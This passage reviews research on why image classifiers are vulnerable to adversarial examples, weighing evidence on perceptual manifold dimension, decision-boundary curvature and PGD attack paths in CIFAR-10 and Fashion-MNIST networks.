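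Unlike the earlier arguments about concentration of measure, this account attributes adversarial examples to the dimension of the region that a network accepts. Training can change that dimension, whereas the number of pixels is fixed and photographs themselves vary in few directions.

### Dimension and robust accuracy

If excess dimension causes vulnerability, the perceptual manifolds of more robust networks should have lower dimension and lie further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies taken from RobustBench. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250 across classes and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150. The table shows four of the networks.

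| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Images sampled from the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | about 300 for dog and horse | Recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable deer, dog and horse |

The squared distance from random noise to the manifold also matched the prediction, falling from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds toward zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

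Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will persist until networks' perceptual manifolds have as few dimensions as people's. They estimate that even the best CIFAR-10 networks would have to go from about 250 dimensions to about 10. They consider this necessary but don't claim it is sufficient. The manifolds of robust networks still vary mostly in different directions from photographs, and the two sets of directions overlap only slightly more than they would by chance.

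Reducing a network's sensitivity can also cause the opposite mistake, where the network gives the same label to an image after it has been changed to show a different object. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations are more likely than ordinary ones to make this mistake.

### Does excess dimension cause the vulnerability?

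None of these experiments changed only the dimension. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and adversarial training could lower the dimension as a side effect of making a network robust.

The estimated dimension may partly measure how far each search had to move from its starting image, which is close to measuring robustness itself. Every search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its sampled images are still almost pure noise. A million images of unaltered uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, which is almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues measured for the ordinary network. A robust network requires larger changes to the noise. If the searches started from photographs instead, tiny changes would again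 be enough for a fragile network, and the samples should have nearly the same low ratio as photographs.

The threshold could also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes most of the images an ordinary network recognises but only the extreme cases for a robust one.

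The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues searched among all possible images for those that a network accepts, but used only photographs to estimate which images people accept. People also recognise cats in cartoons, sketches and very noisy pictures, so the set of images that a person would confidently call a cat must be larger than the set of cat photographs.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a trend in the other direction. The researchers searched for confidently classified images within random slices of the input space. If a slice with only a few dimensions contains such an image, the class region must extend in nearly all the others. In some cases, about ten dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50%, and the class regions of a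 well-trained CIFAR-10 network all had more than 3,000 dimensions.

But in that study, higher dimension was associated with better networks. The dimension rose with network width and the number of training images, and networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and common corruptions. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

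The two studies measured dimension differently, and Fort and colleagues didn't test resistance to adversarial attacks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they count against a simple causal link between dimension and robustness. More training data and ensembling both changed the dimension, but Stutz and colleagues saw no gain in robustness from more data, and Goodfellow and colleagues saw little from ensembling, though with different networks and datasets.

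Robustness doesn't require low dimension in every task, either. Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier, for example, labels an image "white" if its right half is bright enough on average, which restricts only one direction out of 10,000. Its region for "white" therefore has nearly full dimension. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the "frog" manifold of the network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016, barely below that of the network with no robustness.

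A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without using adversarial examples, and then attack them. If their robustness rose, that would suggest that dimension is a cause. The experimenters would have to estimate dimension from several starting points to avoid mistaking a longer search for a change in the manifolds' shape.

### The boundary around real images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions lead from a real image to a nearby error, whereas perceptual manifolds describe the whole input space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions.

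They found all 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one to the next. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a change of length 0.5 along any one of the ten closest directions fooled the network on every image. In an adversarially trained version, a change of that length fooled the network on 28% of images along the closest direction and on 4% along the tenth.

Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against isolated pockets and against the idea that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples. They also tested random directions between the 50 and found that the boundary usually stayed close there too. However, they counted only directions in which the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, which sometimes excluded more than half of them for the ordinary network.

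The 50 directions also show that the boundaries can't all be flat. Moving perpendicular to the shortest route to a flat boundary never crosses it, so nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would provide at most nine directions. Direct measurements confirmed that the boundaries curve, and that adversarial training flattens them and moves them away from the images. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture.

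This supports part of the dimensional account, since errors lie close to an image in many independent directions. But the search also found 50 directions in the adversarially trained network, and stopped there only to save computation. The two networks differed in how far the errors were from the image.

Durgule uses the paths that PGD takes through the input space to warn against inferring robustness from geometry at all. The study compared two small networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST with max-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under attack with a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule recorded their average losses along the attack path with a budget of 0.1, and these were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. But the networks' accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are to be expected.

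Durgule also measured the similarity between successive gradients. At the first step of the attack with a budget of 0.1, it averaged 0.758 in one network and 0.198 in the other, although the two were almost equally robust at that budget. This shows more clearly that networks can differ greatly in the local geometry an attack encounters and still resist it about equally well.
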